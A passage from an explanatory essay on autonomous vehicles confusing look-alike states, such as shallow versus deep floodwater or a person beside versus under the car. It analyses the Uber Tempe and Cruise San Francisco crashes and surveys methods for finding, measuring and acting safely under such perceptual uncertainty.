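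Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, since the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had time to stop. Exponent's claim about human drivers is easier to accept, because a driver who needed more than a second to react to her landing in the lane would probably have hit her too.

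The software then had to work out where on the car the impact was. Its collision detector used tracking data from just before the impact, but the woman was so close and low that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel had run over her.

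The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the location. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and set off again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's motion and made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software stopped the car because of this mismatch. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

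This is model-level aliasing, although the lidar data from the moment of impact, taken alone, look close to sensor-level aliasing. The car had better evidence from a side camera, which recorded her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It also had the wrong location for the object. The failure to identify the object correctly did not affect the manoeuvre, according to Exponent, because the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person.

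### Why a fallback needs its own check

A fallback is what a system does when it can't continue normally. Cruise's pullover was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre suits one of the two look-alike states and causes serious harm in the other:

| True state | Stay still | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Person beside the car, clear of the wheels | Blocks a lane | Clears the lane |
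| Person under the car | Avoids further injury from dragging | Drags the person |

If dragging someone does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a while, then, as in the floodwater example, the car should move only if the odds that a person is underneath are below 1 to 1,000. A car that has just hit someone and lost track of her can't be that confident that no one is there. Moving was therefore also a decision fault, and it offered almost no benefit because the car was already in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit.

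The car chose its fallback using the same faulty description of the scene that had made caution necessary. This is likely to happen often after collisions, because a person touching the car is where its sensors cover worst. A second check helps only if it uses different evidence. Suppose the collision detector gets the location wrong in 1 case in 50, and a separate check misses a trapped person in 1 case in 20. If their errors are independent, both fail in 1 case in 1,000. If the check relies on the same lidar tracks as the detector, it may fail every time the detector does.

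The Cruise car had other evidence to check. Its side camera showed the woman's legs, and she had been in front of the car moments earlier and had not walked away. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote assistance before moving again. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. A short wait would have done little harm on this street, though waiting can be dangerous on a fast road.

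In Tempe, Uber relied on the human operator to take over in an emergency. This could work only if she was watching the road, but the driving system didn't check whether she was before it held off braking. It also didn't alert her when the one-second delay began. The car had a camera facing the operator, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely used its recordings to monitor operators.

In Tempe, the software had observations that would have revealed the woman's path, but it repeatedly stopped using them. In San Francisco, the car's software misjudged the pedestrian's position at impact and then chose a manoeuvre that was safe only if its estimate was right. Keeping her earlier positions would have helped there too, but she had been tumbling through the air, so a straight-line prediction would have been less reliable than in Tempe.

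### What the companies changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. When it resumed in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when the object's label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. The software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if braking could only soften the impact. Uber also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on, put two people in each car, and added a system that sounded a chime when the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds. It limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

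In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time to avoid her. This result supports the diagnosis of model-level aliasing, but Uber ran the test itself. It had also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history. Another developer later acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

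After the San Francisco crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff tried to show the officials a full video, but connection problems probably interrupted it in three meetings, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

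Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October and recalled 950 vehicles in November. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the fault as a risk that the car would wrongly pull over after hitting someone close to the ground in front of it. With the updated collision detector, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The filing does not explain how the new version decides whether to move.

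Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the old software could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so if the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision was about 5% to 40%. The crash is compatible with the estimate, but it fits a rate of one per 10 million miles better than one per 100 million.

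Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise restarted supervised driving in May 2024 but had ceased operations by January 2025.

### What regulators took up

NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation that month, citing the recall and the company's closure. It had opened the case to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, but the recall addressed only what they did after a collision. NHTSA reviewed five collisions with pedestrians and found that the car had tried to avoid the person each time, but that doesn't establish whether the cars slowed down early enough. Koopman points out that the San Francisco car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because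 it predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

After Tempe, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate each one. NHTSA's voluntary guidance already listed fallbacks and behaviour after a crash as topics to cover. A self-assessment alone is not enough, since Cruise had published one in 2022 that described how its cars would pull over after a malfunction. The evaluation matters more, because an outside reviewer could have asked how a car would confirm that nobody was underneath it.

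NTSB also asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a risk management plan before testing there, and to have experts review the applications. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system, and closed that recommendation in April 2024. None of these recommendations would require other developers to follow a technical rule, such as keeping an object's history when its label changes.

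NTSB is investigating another collision with a pedestrian who was crossing the street away from an intersection. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The findings are preliminary and do not yet show whether the car misread the child's path or had too little time to stop.

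## Finding and measuring look-alike states before deployment

Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, and the software still discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's label. Routine driving reveals look-alike pairs slowly because the dangerous state in each pair is rare. Developers can instead search for pairs deliberately and then measure how well the system distinguishes the two states.

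### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose a detector classifies 100,000 scenes of water on the road, and 10 of them are deep floods. If it calls every scene shallow, it is right 99.99% of the time and misses every flood. Here it is beside two other invented detectors, with the earlier costs of 1,000 for driving into deep water and 1 for a needless stop:

| Detector | Floods missed | Needless stops | Accuracy | Balanced error rate | Total cost |
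|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything shallow | 10 | 0 | 99.99% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1,000 | 99.00% | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Misses one flood | 1 | 0 | 99.999% | 5% | 1,000 |

The cautious detector has the lowest accuracy, although it does a tenth as much harm as the detector that labels everything shallow. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) prefer the balanced error rate, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, when one class is rare. A detector that has learned nothing scores 50% on this measure, however rare floods are.

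The balanced rate still does not account for how much harm each type of error does. In this example, the cautious detector and the one that misses a single flood do equal harm, but their balanced rates differ by a factor of ten. It is safer to report missed hazards and false alarms separately for each look-alike pair.

### Recording the same place in both states

The simplest way to get a pair is to drive the same route with the same sensors in both states, match the recordings by position, and check whether the software's description of the scene changes. Malone and colleagues recorded both states for FRED, the flooded-road dataset, by returning to flooded sites when they were dry.

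They waited months for the water to drain and any damage to be repaired, so the dry recordings may not show the road as it was under the flood. Light and vegetation also change over months, and a network could learn to tell the flooded recordings from the dry ones by the colour of the grass. Several dry visits in different conditions would make that shortcut less useful.

A flooded road is also easy to tell from a dry one. The most important distinction for a car to make is between shallow and deep water in the same dip. Testing this requires recordings at several depths as the water rises or drains, with a gauge to measure the true depth. I know of no driving dataset that includes such recordings.

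Paired recording covers only the places and hazards that somebody chose to record. Some dangerous states, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus, are too risky to stage with real people.

### Searching stored data for near neighbours

A company with millions of recorded moments can look for pairs it already has. Niu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation*, describe a search of this kind for a simulated control system. Their expert controller knows two hidden quantities, and the controller they want to deploy has only ordinary measurements. The search goes as follows:

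1. Store each moment's measurements together with the action that the expert chose.
2. Rescale the measurements so that no single one dominates the distance between moments.
3. For each moment, find the nearest neighbours recorded under different hidden conditions.
4. Keep every pair whose measurements are closer than a threshold ε but whose expert actions differ by more than a threshold τ.

For a car, engineers could supply the expert's knowledge in hindsight by measuring the depth of a flood and labeling each approach to it "cross" or "stop".

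A larger network can't help when two moments have identical measurements but need different actions, as Niu and colleagues point out. *Value as Memory* (2026) extends the argument to inputs that are merely similar, which it calls soft aliasing. It derives a lower bound on a robot policy's error when such inputs need different actions. Giving the policy extra stored information can lower this bound by moving the two inputs further apart.

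Past measurements can sometimes distinguish states that look the same in a single measurement. In Niu and colleagues' system, a measured rate of change equals an unknown gain times a known quantity, plus an unknown disturbance. If the known quantity is 1 and the rate is 5, the gain could be 2 and the disturbance 3, or the gain could be 4 and the disturbance 1. A second measurement, with a quantity of 2 and a rate of 7, leaves only a gain of 2 and a disturbance of 3. This works only if the quantity changes between measurements while the gain and disturbance stay the same. Similarly, recording more frames of still, brown water adds almost no information when the car is parked, but an approaching car at least records the water from different angles.

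*IntentVLA* used a search of this kind and found that about half of a moment's nearest neighbours belonged to a different intention. Frames recorded moments apart look alike, so searches within a single recording required a gap of 20 frames. A second image model gave almost the same share, so the result didn't depend on one model's way of summarizing images.

*IntentVLA* then tested whether earlier frames helped a robot policy tell apart the look-alike states in each pair. A policy that used only the current frame succeeded in 9.0% of trials. Adding the last four frames raised this to 10.4%, while adding four frames spread over the last 16 raised it to 28.1%. *IntentVLA*'s method, which summarizes recent frames separately, reached 45.8%. A policy with a memory that merges similar entries reached 14.9%, possibly because merging averaged the look-alike moments together.

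A neighbour search depends on the labels. If every flood in the log is labelled "wet road, continue", all the neighbours have the same label and the search returns nothing.

### Generating matched pairs

Image generators and simulators can produce the dangerous state in a look-alike pair without endangering anyone. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserted 50 types of object into 29 driving scenes to produce 3,536 test images. The road, the car's recent motion and its route stay fixed while the object changes, for example from a plastic bag to a fallen tree. Reviewers listed the acceptable actions for each image. Three of them, working independently, gave identical lists for 78.5% of the images they labelled.

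The tested models take an image and text and choose an action such as slowing down or moving left. Each figure below is the percentage of acceptable choices:

| Model | People and animals | Blocked road | Harmless object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7 | 81.0 | 91.5 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B, a driving model | 99.7 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 36.2 | 38.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on ordinary driving | 29.3 | 16.9 | 88.3 |
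| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained with KPA | 82.5 | 69.7 | 83.7 |

Training Qwen3-VL-2B on ordinary driving raised its accuracy on ordinary scenes from 12.4% to 58.3% but cut its overall accuracy on CoLT-Drive from 50.3% to 32.4%. A developer who checked only ordinary scenes would have seen only a large improvement. KPA, the team's own training method, keeps more of the original model's general knowledge. It did much better on people, animals and blocked roads, but somewhat worse on harmless objects.

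Tang and colleagues score each image separately. A stricter test would count a pair as correct only if the model handled both images correctly. If each blocked road is paired with a harmless object, GPT-5.5's scores imply that it got somewhere between 72.5% and 81% of pairs right. The version trained on ordinary driving got at most 16.9% right. The two images should also have no acceptable action in common, because otherwise a model could pass by always slowing down. The KPA version chose to slow down in 84.7% of its answers.

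Flaws in generated images can make a test too easy or too hard. The four versions of Qwen3-VL-2B ranked in the same order on 75 real images of unusual situations as on the generated ones, which is somewhat reassuring. Tang and colleagues still warn against treating the score as a measure of real-world safety, because nothing in the test moves and the model's choice has no consequences.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that can generate camera and lidar data for rare events and lets engineers change a scene with a written prompt. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists a flooded residential area among its examples. This was two months before the San Antonio accident, but it is unclear whether Waymo had used the simulator to compare shallow water with deep water.

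Such a comparison would require accurate physics. The simulator learned about the world largely from ordinary video and converts that knowledge into lidar readings. If it gave deep water a distinctive lidar pattern that real water doesn't produce, a car could pass every simulated test and still drive into a flood.

### Injecting perception errors

Engineers can also work backwards from the crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, fed false descriptions of the scene to a simulated car's planner and looked for the smallest errors that made it crash:

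1. Run the drive with perfect perception.
2. Delete one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole drive, and repeat this for each vehicle. Keep the vehicles whose deletion causes a collision.
3. Shorten each deletion by repeated halving to find the briefest gap that still causes a collision.
4. Restore some of the missing detections with small errors in position and direction. Keep a change if it raises the perception score and the car still crashes.

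They found such errors for two planners in city and highway scenarios. The false descriptions contained only a few errors, which came at the worst moments. They still scored very highly on standard measures of perception quality because those measures average over many objects and frames. The dangerous errors were also isolated, so a tester who added random noise could easily miss them.

The same method could test what happens when a system mistakes one state for another. Engineers could replace "deep" with "shallow", or a frontal impact with a side impact. Making the second substitution in a simulation with a person under the car would have exposed the fault in Cruise's pullover maneuver before the San Francisco crash.

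Error injection shows which confusions would cause harm, but not whether the sensors and software would ever produce them. It also works only if the car has a separate planner with an input that engineers can edit. Some newer systems have no separate planner and use one network to go directly from sensor data to steering.

### Mining incidents and near misses

After an incident, engineers can search the logs for the most similar harmless moment to complete the look-alike pair. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide more cases to study. Useful signs include hard braking, a question to remote assistance, an object that vanishes from the software's description, and two cars from the same fleet that act differently at the same place. Waymo found the cause of its school-bus fault after its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often.

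Mining logs misses dangerous states that happened to end well. A car that crosses water just below its depth limit records an ordinary trip, and that trip may later serve as evidence that such water is safe. The logs also depend on what the software recognized, so an automatic search for stop arms won't find an event in which the software never detected the stop arm.

All five methods are therefore weakest on pairs that nobody thought to label. Czarnecki and Salay (2018) conclude in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* that finding such unknown situations takes extensive testing and data collection in the field. Records from outside the car can help. A company could match its logs by time and place with flood gauges, road-closure notices and school-bus cameras, then examine every case where the car detected nothing.

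Developers can also search for candidate look-alike states without labels. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for pairs of images that one model can't tell apart but another can. It selected pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP, an image model trained with captions, and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which is trained on images alone. A person could then judge whether the two images in each pair call for different actions. This search would still miss pairs that both models confuse.

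### Estimating the lowest possible error

Once engineers have enough examples of both states, they can estimate how well any software could separate them. The total variation formula gives the exact answer but requires the probability of every reading in each state. Cover and Hart found a way to bracket the answer using nearest neighbours. Engineers store a large set of labelled readings, give each new reading the label of its nearest stored neighbour, and count the mistakes. With two states and unlimited data, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, give the bound as

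R / (1 + √(1 − 2R)) ≤ lowest possible error ≤ R,

where R is the nearest-neighbour error. If R is 18%, the square root is 0.8 and the lower limit is 0.18 / 1.8, or 10%. The best achievable error is then between 10% and 18%.

A simple case shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose every reading has a 10% chance of coming from the less likely of two states. The best guess is then wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour is practically the same reading, so its label is an independent draw with the same odds. The reading's own label and its neighbour's therefore disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

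The condition of unlimited data is hard to meet. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested several estimators on artificial data with known Bayes error rates. Getting a 95% range narrower than 5 percentage points took at least 1,000 examples of each class, and 2,500 when each example had only four features. A camera image has millions of values. With too few examples, the nearest neighbours can be far away, so R tends to be too high and engineers may blame a sensor that is good enough.

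Ushio and colleagues estimate the lowest possible error from probabilities instead of neighbours. If people can accurately estimate the probability that each scene is dangerous, and half the scenes are dangerous, the lowest possible error is the average probability of the less likely state. For four scenes with probabilities of 5%, 20%, 80% and 95%, it is the average of 5%, 20%, 20% and 5%, or 12.5%. With correct probabilities, an estimate from 1,000 scenes is within about 2 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence.

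Rare hazards require far more scenes. If 1% of the scenes are dangerous and that share is unknown, Ushio and colleagues' formula for the balanced error rate requires about 1.6 million scenes to guarantee an error of at most 5 percentage points. Fewer might be enough in practice.

The probabilities may also be wrong. According to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), using distorted probabilities directly can make the estimate unreasonably high. For floods, I worry more about an estimate that is too low. If ten people all judge deep brown water in a photograph to be shallow, the estimated error for that scene is close to zero, even though the photograph may not show how deep the water is.

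### Comparing raw readings with internal features

The nearest-neighbour test can locate where a distinction disappears. Engineers run it on the raw readings, then on the numbers the car's software computes from them. Renggli and colleagues note that a fixed transformation of the data can never reduce the lowest possible error.

Suppose the raw readings give a nearest-neighbour error of 18% and the internal features give 40%. The best possible error is between 10% and 18% for the readings and between about 28% and 40% for the features. These ranges don't overlap, so with enough data the software has lost part of the difference, which is model-level aliasing. Other results need more care:

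| Error on raw readings | Error on internal features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 40% | Model-level aliasing |
| 45% | 45% | Sensor-level aliasing, or too little data |
| 45% | 18% | Too little data for the raw test; the readings do separate the states |
| 2% | 2%, but the car drives on | Probably a decision fault |

The estimated error is often lower on the features than on the readings, even though the features are computed from the readings. A passing cloud can change millions of pixels between two photographs of the same flood, so the nearest neighbours in raw pixels are almost random. Good features don't depend on the cloud. Renggli and colleagues therefore try more than 15 transformations and take the lowest estimate.

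If a classifier can separate the two states in new recordings without relying on a shortcut such as the location, that proves the readings contain a difference. A failure is only weak evidence that the readings are the same, because a better classifier might succeed. Engineers can therefore confirm model-level aliasing with one successful classifier, but they can only build up evidence for sensor-level aliasing.

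### Limits for a whole task

A classification error doesn't directly limit how well a robot can do a task, since the right action may not depend on the state. The bound derived by Majumdar and colleagues takes the task into account. For a single decision, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the calculation has three parts:

1. Find q, the best average reward possible with the sensor switched off.
2. Calculate I, the mutual information, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the state on average.
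3. Find the largest p that satisfies p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I.

No controller using that sensor can earn an average reward above p, whatever its software. For example, suppose two states are equally likely, the right choice earns a reward of 1, and the sensor is right 80% of the time. With the sensor off, q is 0.5. The mutual information is 0.193, and the largest p is 0.8. A controller that follows the sensor earns exactly that average reward.

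The bound may be useless for rare hazards. In the flood example with 1% deep water, if we scale the rewards so that driving into deep water earns 0 and the right choice earns 1, always stopping earns 0.99901, and the 80% sensor can't improve on that. The formula gives a limit of 1, which is true but doesn't rule out perfect performance, so we can't use it to judge the sensor.

For a sequence of decisions, Majumdar and colleagues compute their bound by working backwards from the last step. In one test, a robot moves along a row of squares that includes a goal and a pit of lava. Moving left once and then right twice reaches the goal from any starting square, so the robot doesn't need a sensor. This plan earns an average reward of 3.425 over five steps, slightly below the bound of 3.5 for a sensor that reports squares at random.

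The method can also prove that one sensor is better than another for a given task. If a controller using radar scored above the limit for cameras, no improvement in camera software could match it. Majumdar and colleagues mention the dispute over Tesla's camera-only approach as a motivation. Settling that dispute with this method would require a model, which nobody has, of how likely each camera image is in each state, including in fog and glare.

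### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a system meets a dangerous state n times and handles every encounter correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs. If 1 in 10,000 water scenes is a deep flood, a fleet would need about 30 million water scenes to meet 3,000 deep floods by chance, so paired recording and simulation are worth the effort.

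Independent encounters are hard to collect. Three thousand frames of one flood are closer to one encounter than to 3,000. FRED has thousands of samples, but only three of its sites had serious flooding. If each of those sites counts as one encounter, a detector that found the water at all three could still miss up to 63% of such floods (a sample this small requires the exact formula).

The encounters also have to resemble those the car will meet. If 3,000 clean tests are divided equally among ten conditions, such as night, heavy rain and muddy water, each condition has only 300. The bound for night driving is then 1%, not 0.1%. Strictly, a software update that could affect the result also restarts the count, although engineers can replay old recordings through the new version. Engineers can make n as large as they like by simulating encounters, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated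 floods.

### ISO 21448 and safety cases

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a vehicle can cause when nothing in it is broken, a subject called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. Lidar that gets no echo from water is working normally, so ISO 21448 applies to a car that drives into a flood for that reason.

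Under ISO 21448, developers must identify hazardous behaviour and the conditions that could trigger it, then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must test known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the system after release. For look-alike states, this means identifying the two situations that look the same, testing the system in both, and giving evidence that the search for other pairs was thorough. The standard doesn't set a maximum miss rate for floods, so developers have to choose and justify their own targets.

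Developers usually present that justification as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found that earlier safety cases did not connect claims about the whole car, such as its crashes per million miles, to claims about its perception, such as that it finds 87% of traffic lights. Their template connects the two through patterns of perception errors that would cause a crash in a particular scenario. For each pattern, the developer has to limit how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often they lead to a crash.

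With invented numbers, suppose a car meets deep water once every million miles, wrongly treats it as shallow in 1 case in 1,000, and has a serious accident in half of those cases:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = one serious accident per 2 billion miles.

To support the figure of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. With only 300, the developer could claim no better than 1 in 100, and the calculated accident rate would be one per 200 million miles.

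A pattern of errors can extend over time. Missing a vehicle in one frame may be harmless, while missing it in 30% of frames within 20 metres could cause a crash. Salay and colleagues also split the error rate by conditions that affect perception, so that good results in clear weather don't obscure bad ones in fog. The perception argument depends on every other part of the car working as designed. It would not have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault, in which the cars stopped for the bus and then moved off, so a developer needs a separate argument about the car's decisions.

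The template also requires a claim that the listed patterns cover every hazardous perception error in the scenario. This is the hardest claim to support, because a pair of look-alike states that nobody thought of is missing from both the list and the tests. If a car on the road confuses two states that the safety case never mentions, the claim was false, and the developer has to revise the argument even if nobody was hurt.

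## Acting safely when the state is uncertain

Even a thorough search before deployment will miss some look-alike pairs, and a moving car that meets one still has to act. It can gather more evidence or choose an action that does little harm in either state. Its operator can also keep it away from places where such uncertainty is likely. All of these options have drawbacks. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stalled across the city, and one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

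### Adding a different kind of sensor

A second sensor helps if it responds to a physical difference that the first one misses. The gain depends on how often both are wrong together. In the flood example, two 80% readings of "shallow" justified driving on if their errors were independent. If the second sensor repeats the first sensor's reading half the time, the combined factor drops from 16 to 6, below the ten required, and the car should stop.

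Radar could help Tesla's camera-only cars in fog, but it can't measure the depth of muddy water. A sensor on the underside of the car could measure the depth directly, though only once the wheels were in the water.

### Moving or waiting to find out

Sometimes the car can get better evidence by moving closer. The *value of information* is how much that evidence would lower the expected loss from the car's best choice. A closer look is worth taking if this value is greater than the expected loss from looking.

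Suppose water covers the only open lane of a busy street, so stopping costs 20 whatever the depth. The other flood figures stay the same, so driving on costs 10 on average and beats stopping. The car could also creep forward, at a cost of 2, until it sees a post that removes all doubt about the depth. It would then have to stop only 1 time in 100:

2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2.

The information itself lowers the expected cost from 10 to 0.2. It is worth 9.8, well over the 2 that creeping costs. The answer changes with the chance of deep water:

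| Chance of deep water | Best cost without looking | Cost with full information | Value of information | Creep forward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |
| 1% | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 | Yes |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 1 | No |

Information is worth little when the probability of danger is very low or very high, because it would rarely change what the car does. It is also worth little when the penalty for a needless stop is small. In the original flood example, that penalty is 1 and the penalty for creeping forward is 2, so creeping forward is never worthwhile.

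A closer look usually leaves some doubt. When the chance of deep water is 1%, a look that is right 80% of the time saves 3.9, which still justifies creeping, but one that is right 70% of the time saves only 0.9. The movement must also be safe in both states, which Cruise's pullover was not.

Waiting works when the state will become clear, as when a school bus folds in its stop arm. It doesn't help with muddy water, which stays muddy and may rise. An electric car also can't wait indefinitely. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July in 2026.

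### Planning over beliefs

Belief-space planning extends the same calculation over several steps. For each possible action, the planner considers the observations that might follow, updates the belief for each one, and averages the resulting losses, weighted by probability. It may then choose a longer route because a landmark on the way would let the robot determine its position.

Pathak and colleagues' planner allows for the robot misidentifying the object it is looking at, which many such planners assume never happens. For each future observation, the planner weights every scene that could have produced it. It can also penalise any remaining ambiguity, which favours viewpoints from which the robot can tell two similar rooms apart. They tested the planner in simulation.

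The amount of calculation grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead. With three actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 30 branches after one step and about 24 million after five. Exact solutions are impractical for all but the smallest problems, so planners use approximations. The planner also can't check for states that its model leaves out. If the model has no state for "the road has washed away", the planner assigns no value to checking whether it has.

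Whitehead and Ballard's older "lion" algorithm avoids ambiguous states without calculating probabilities, by suppressing descriptions whose predicted reward is too high. Their robot could take physical actions, which moved blocks, and perceptual actions, which changed only what it attended to. They also point out that the robot needs to look at the right things to learn the task, but needs to know the task to find out which things those are. Their program learned easy cases first and built on those.

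In the model, time advances only when the robot acts physically, so looking takes no time. A car has to keep driving while it looks, and on a flooded road it may never get the unambiguous view that the algorithm needs.

### Remembering earlier observations

A system with memory can use what its sensors detected earlier. Suppose a car sees a school bus's extended stop arm before a truck hides it. If stops last 30 seconds on average and can end at any moment, there is a 94% chance that the arm is still out two seconds later. After a minute the chance is 14%, which is still far too high for the car to pass the bus.

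Memory fails if the software discards it, as Uber's did in Tempe, or attaches it to the wrong object. If two buses stop one behind the other, the software might remember that the first bus's arm was folded and assume the same of the second. A record can also go out of date, so the software needs to estimate how quickly the world changes.

### Maps, warnings and other vehicles' reports

Outside information, such as a storm warning, changes the estimated probability of danger before the car takes its own readings. But it can arrive too late, as the flood alert did in Atlanta.

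A report from another vehicle can also go out of date. If a car crossed 25 cm of water ten minutes ago and the level has risen by 1 cm a minute, the water is now 35 cm deep. Reports from one fleet share that fleet's errors. A hundred cars with the same software fault may all report that a closed lane is open, and their reports together provide little more evidence than one.

The information also has to reach the software that plans the route. During the San Francisco power cut, the city sent driverless-car companies two messages to avoid the area around a fire. A Waymo still blocked a fire crew that was heading there, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). At a hearing in March, city departments asked Waymo to connect these messages to its software, but the company's representative would not commit to doing so, according to KQED's *Is Waymo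 Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

### Declining to decide

In *selective prediction*, a classifier gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This works only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier is given 10,000 stretches of water, of which 100 are deep floods and the rest are shallow puddles. Its only mistakes are to label 40 of the floods as puddles. It gives no answer in the 500 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 10 of those mistakes. The other 30 floods look just like puddles, so it mislabels them with high confidence. Its error rate on the cases it answers is only 0.3%, but it still misses 30 of the 100 floods.

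*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. For a guarantee of 95%, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Collect 999 scenes with known answers that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each scene a score for how badly the true answer fits the classifier's output, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
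4. For a new scene, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The resulting set may contain "shallow", "deep", both or neither, and the car drives on only if it contains "shallow" alone. If the new scene comes from the same mix as the other 999, its true answer's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. At least 950 of those ranks are within the threshold, so the set contains the true answer at least 95% of the time, however poor the classifier is.

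But that is an average over all scenes. If 1% of the water is deep, the sets could contain the true answer for 96% of shallow water and for none of the deep water:

0.99 × 96% + 0.01 × 0% = 95.04%.

The guarantee holds even though the method misses every flood. A storm with 30% deep water changes the mix, and the same sets would then be right only 67% of the time.

Engineers can set a separate threshold using only examples of deep water. They need at least 999 of them to guarantee that the set includes "deep" for 99.9% of floods. With fewer, the method has to include "deep" in every set. Even with enough examples, it can't overcome sensor-level aliasing. A sensor that is right 80% of the time reads "shallow" over one flood in five, so the set must include "deep" after almost every reading, and the car will stop for almost every puddle.

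Stopping for everything also has drawbacks. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) measured them in a driving simulator by adding false objects to the scene description that a simulated car received. When the car reacted to all of these objects, it had no collisions, but its average speed fell from 4.2 to 3.2 metres per second and it drove more jerkily. Discarding low-confidence detections brought the speed back up to 4.0 metres per second, but the car had collisions in 5% of runs.

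Their own method passed each detection's confidence to the planner, which had learned from an expert that could see the true scene. This restored the full 4.2 metres per second, slightly faster than with the threshold, but 5% of runs still ended in a collision, the same rate as with the threshold. The most cautious car was still the safest. The test was also fairly easy, because false objects usually had lower confidence than real ones and lasted only two or three frames. In a true look-alike pair, the confidence may be the same for both.

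### Asking a person

A person can sometimes recognize what the software can't. Waymo wrote in a February 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Agents typically answer within seconds and can suggest a path, but they don't steer, and the car's software can reject their advice. The software resolves most of the problems it sends to agents before they reply.

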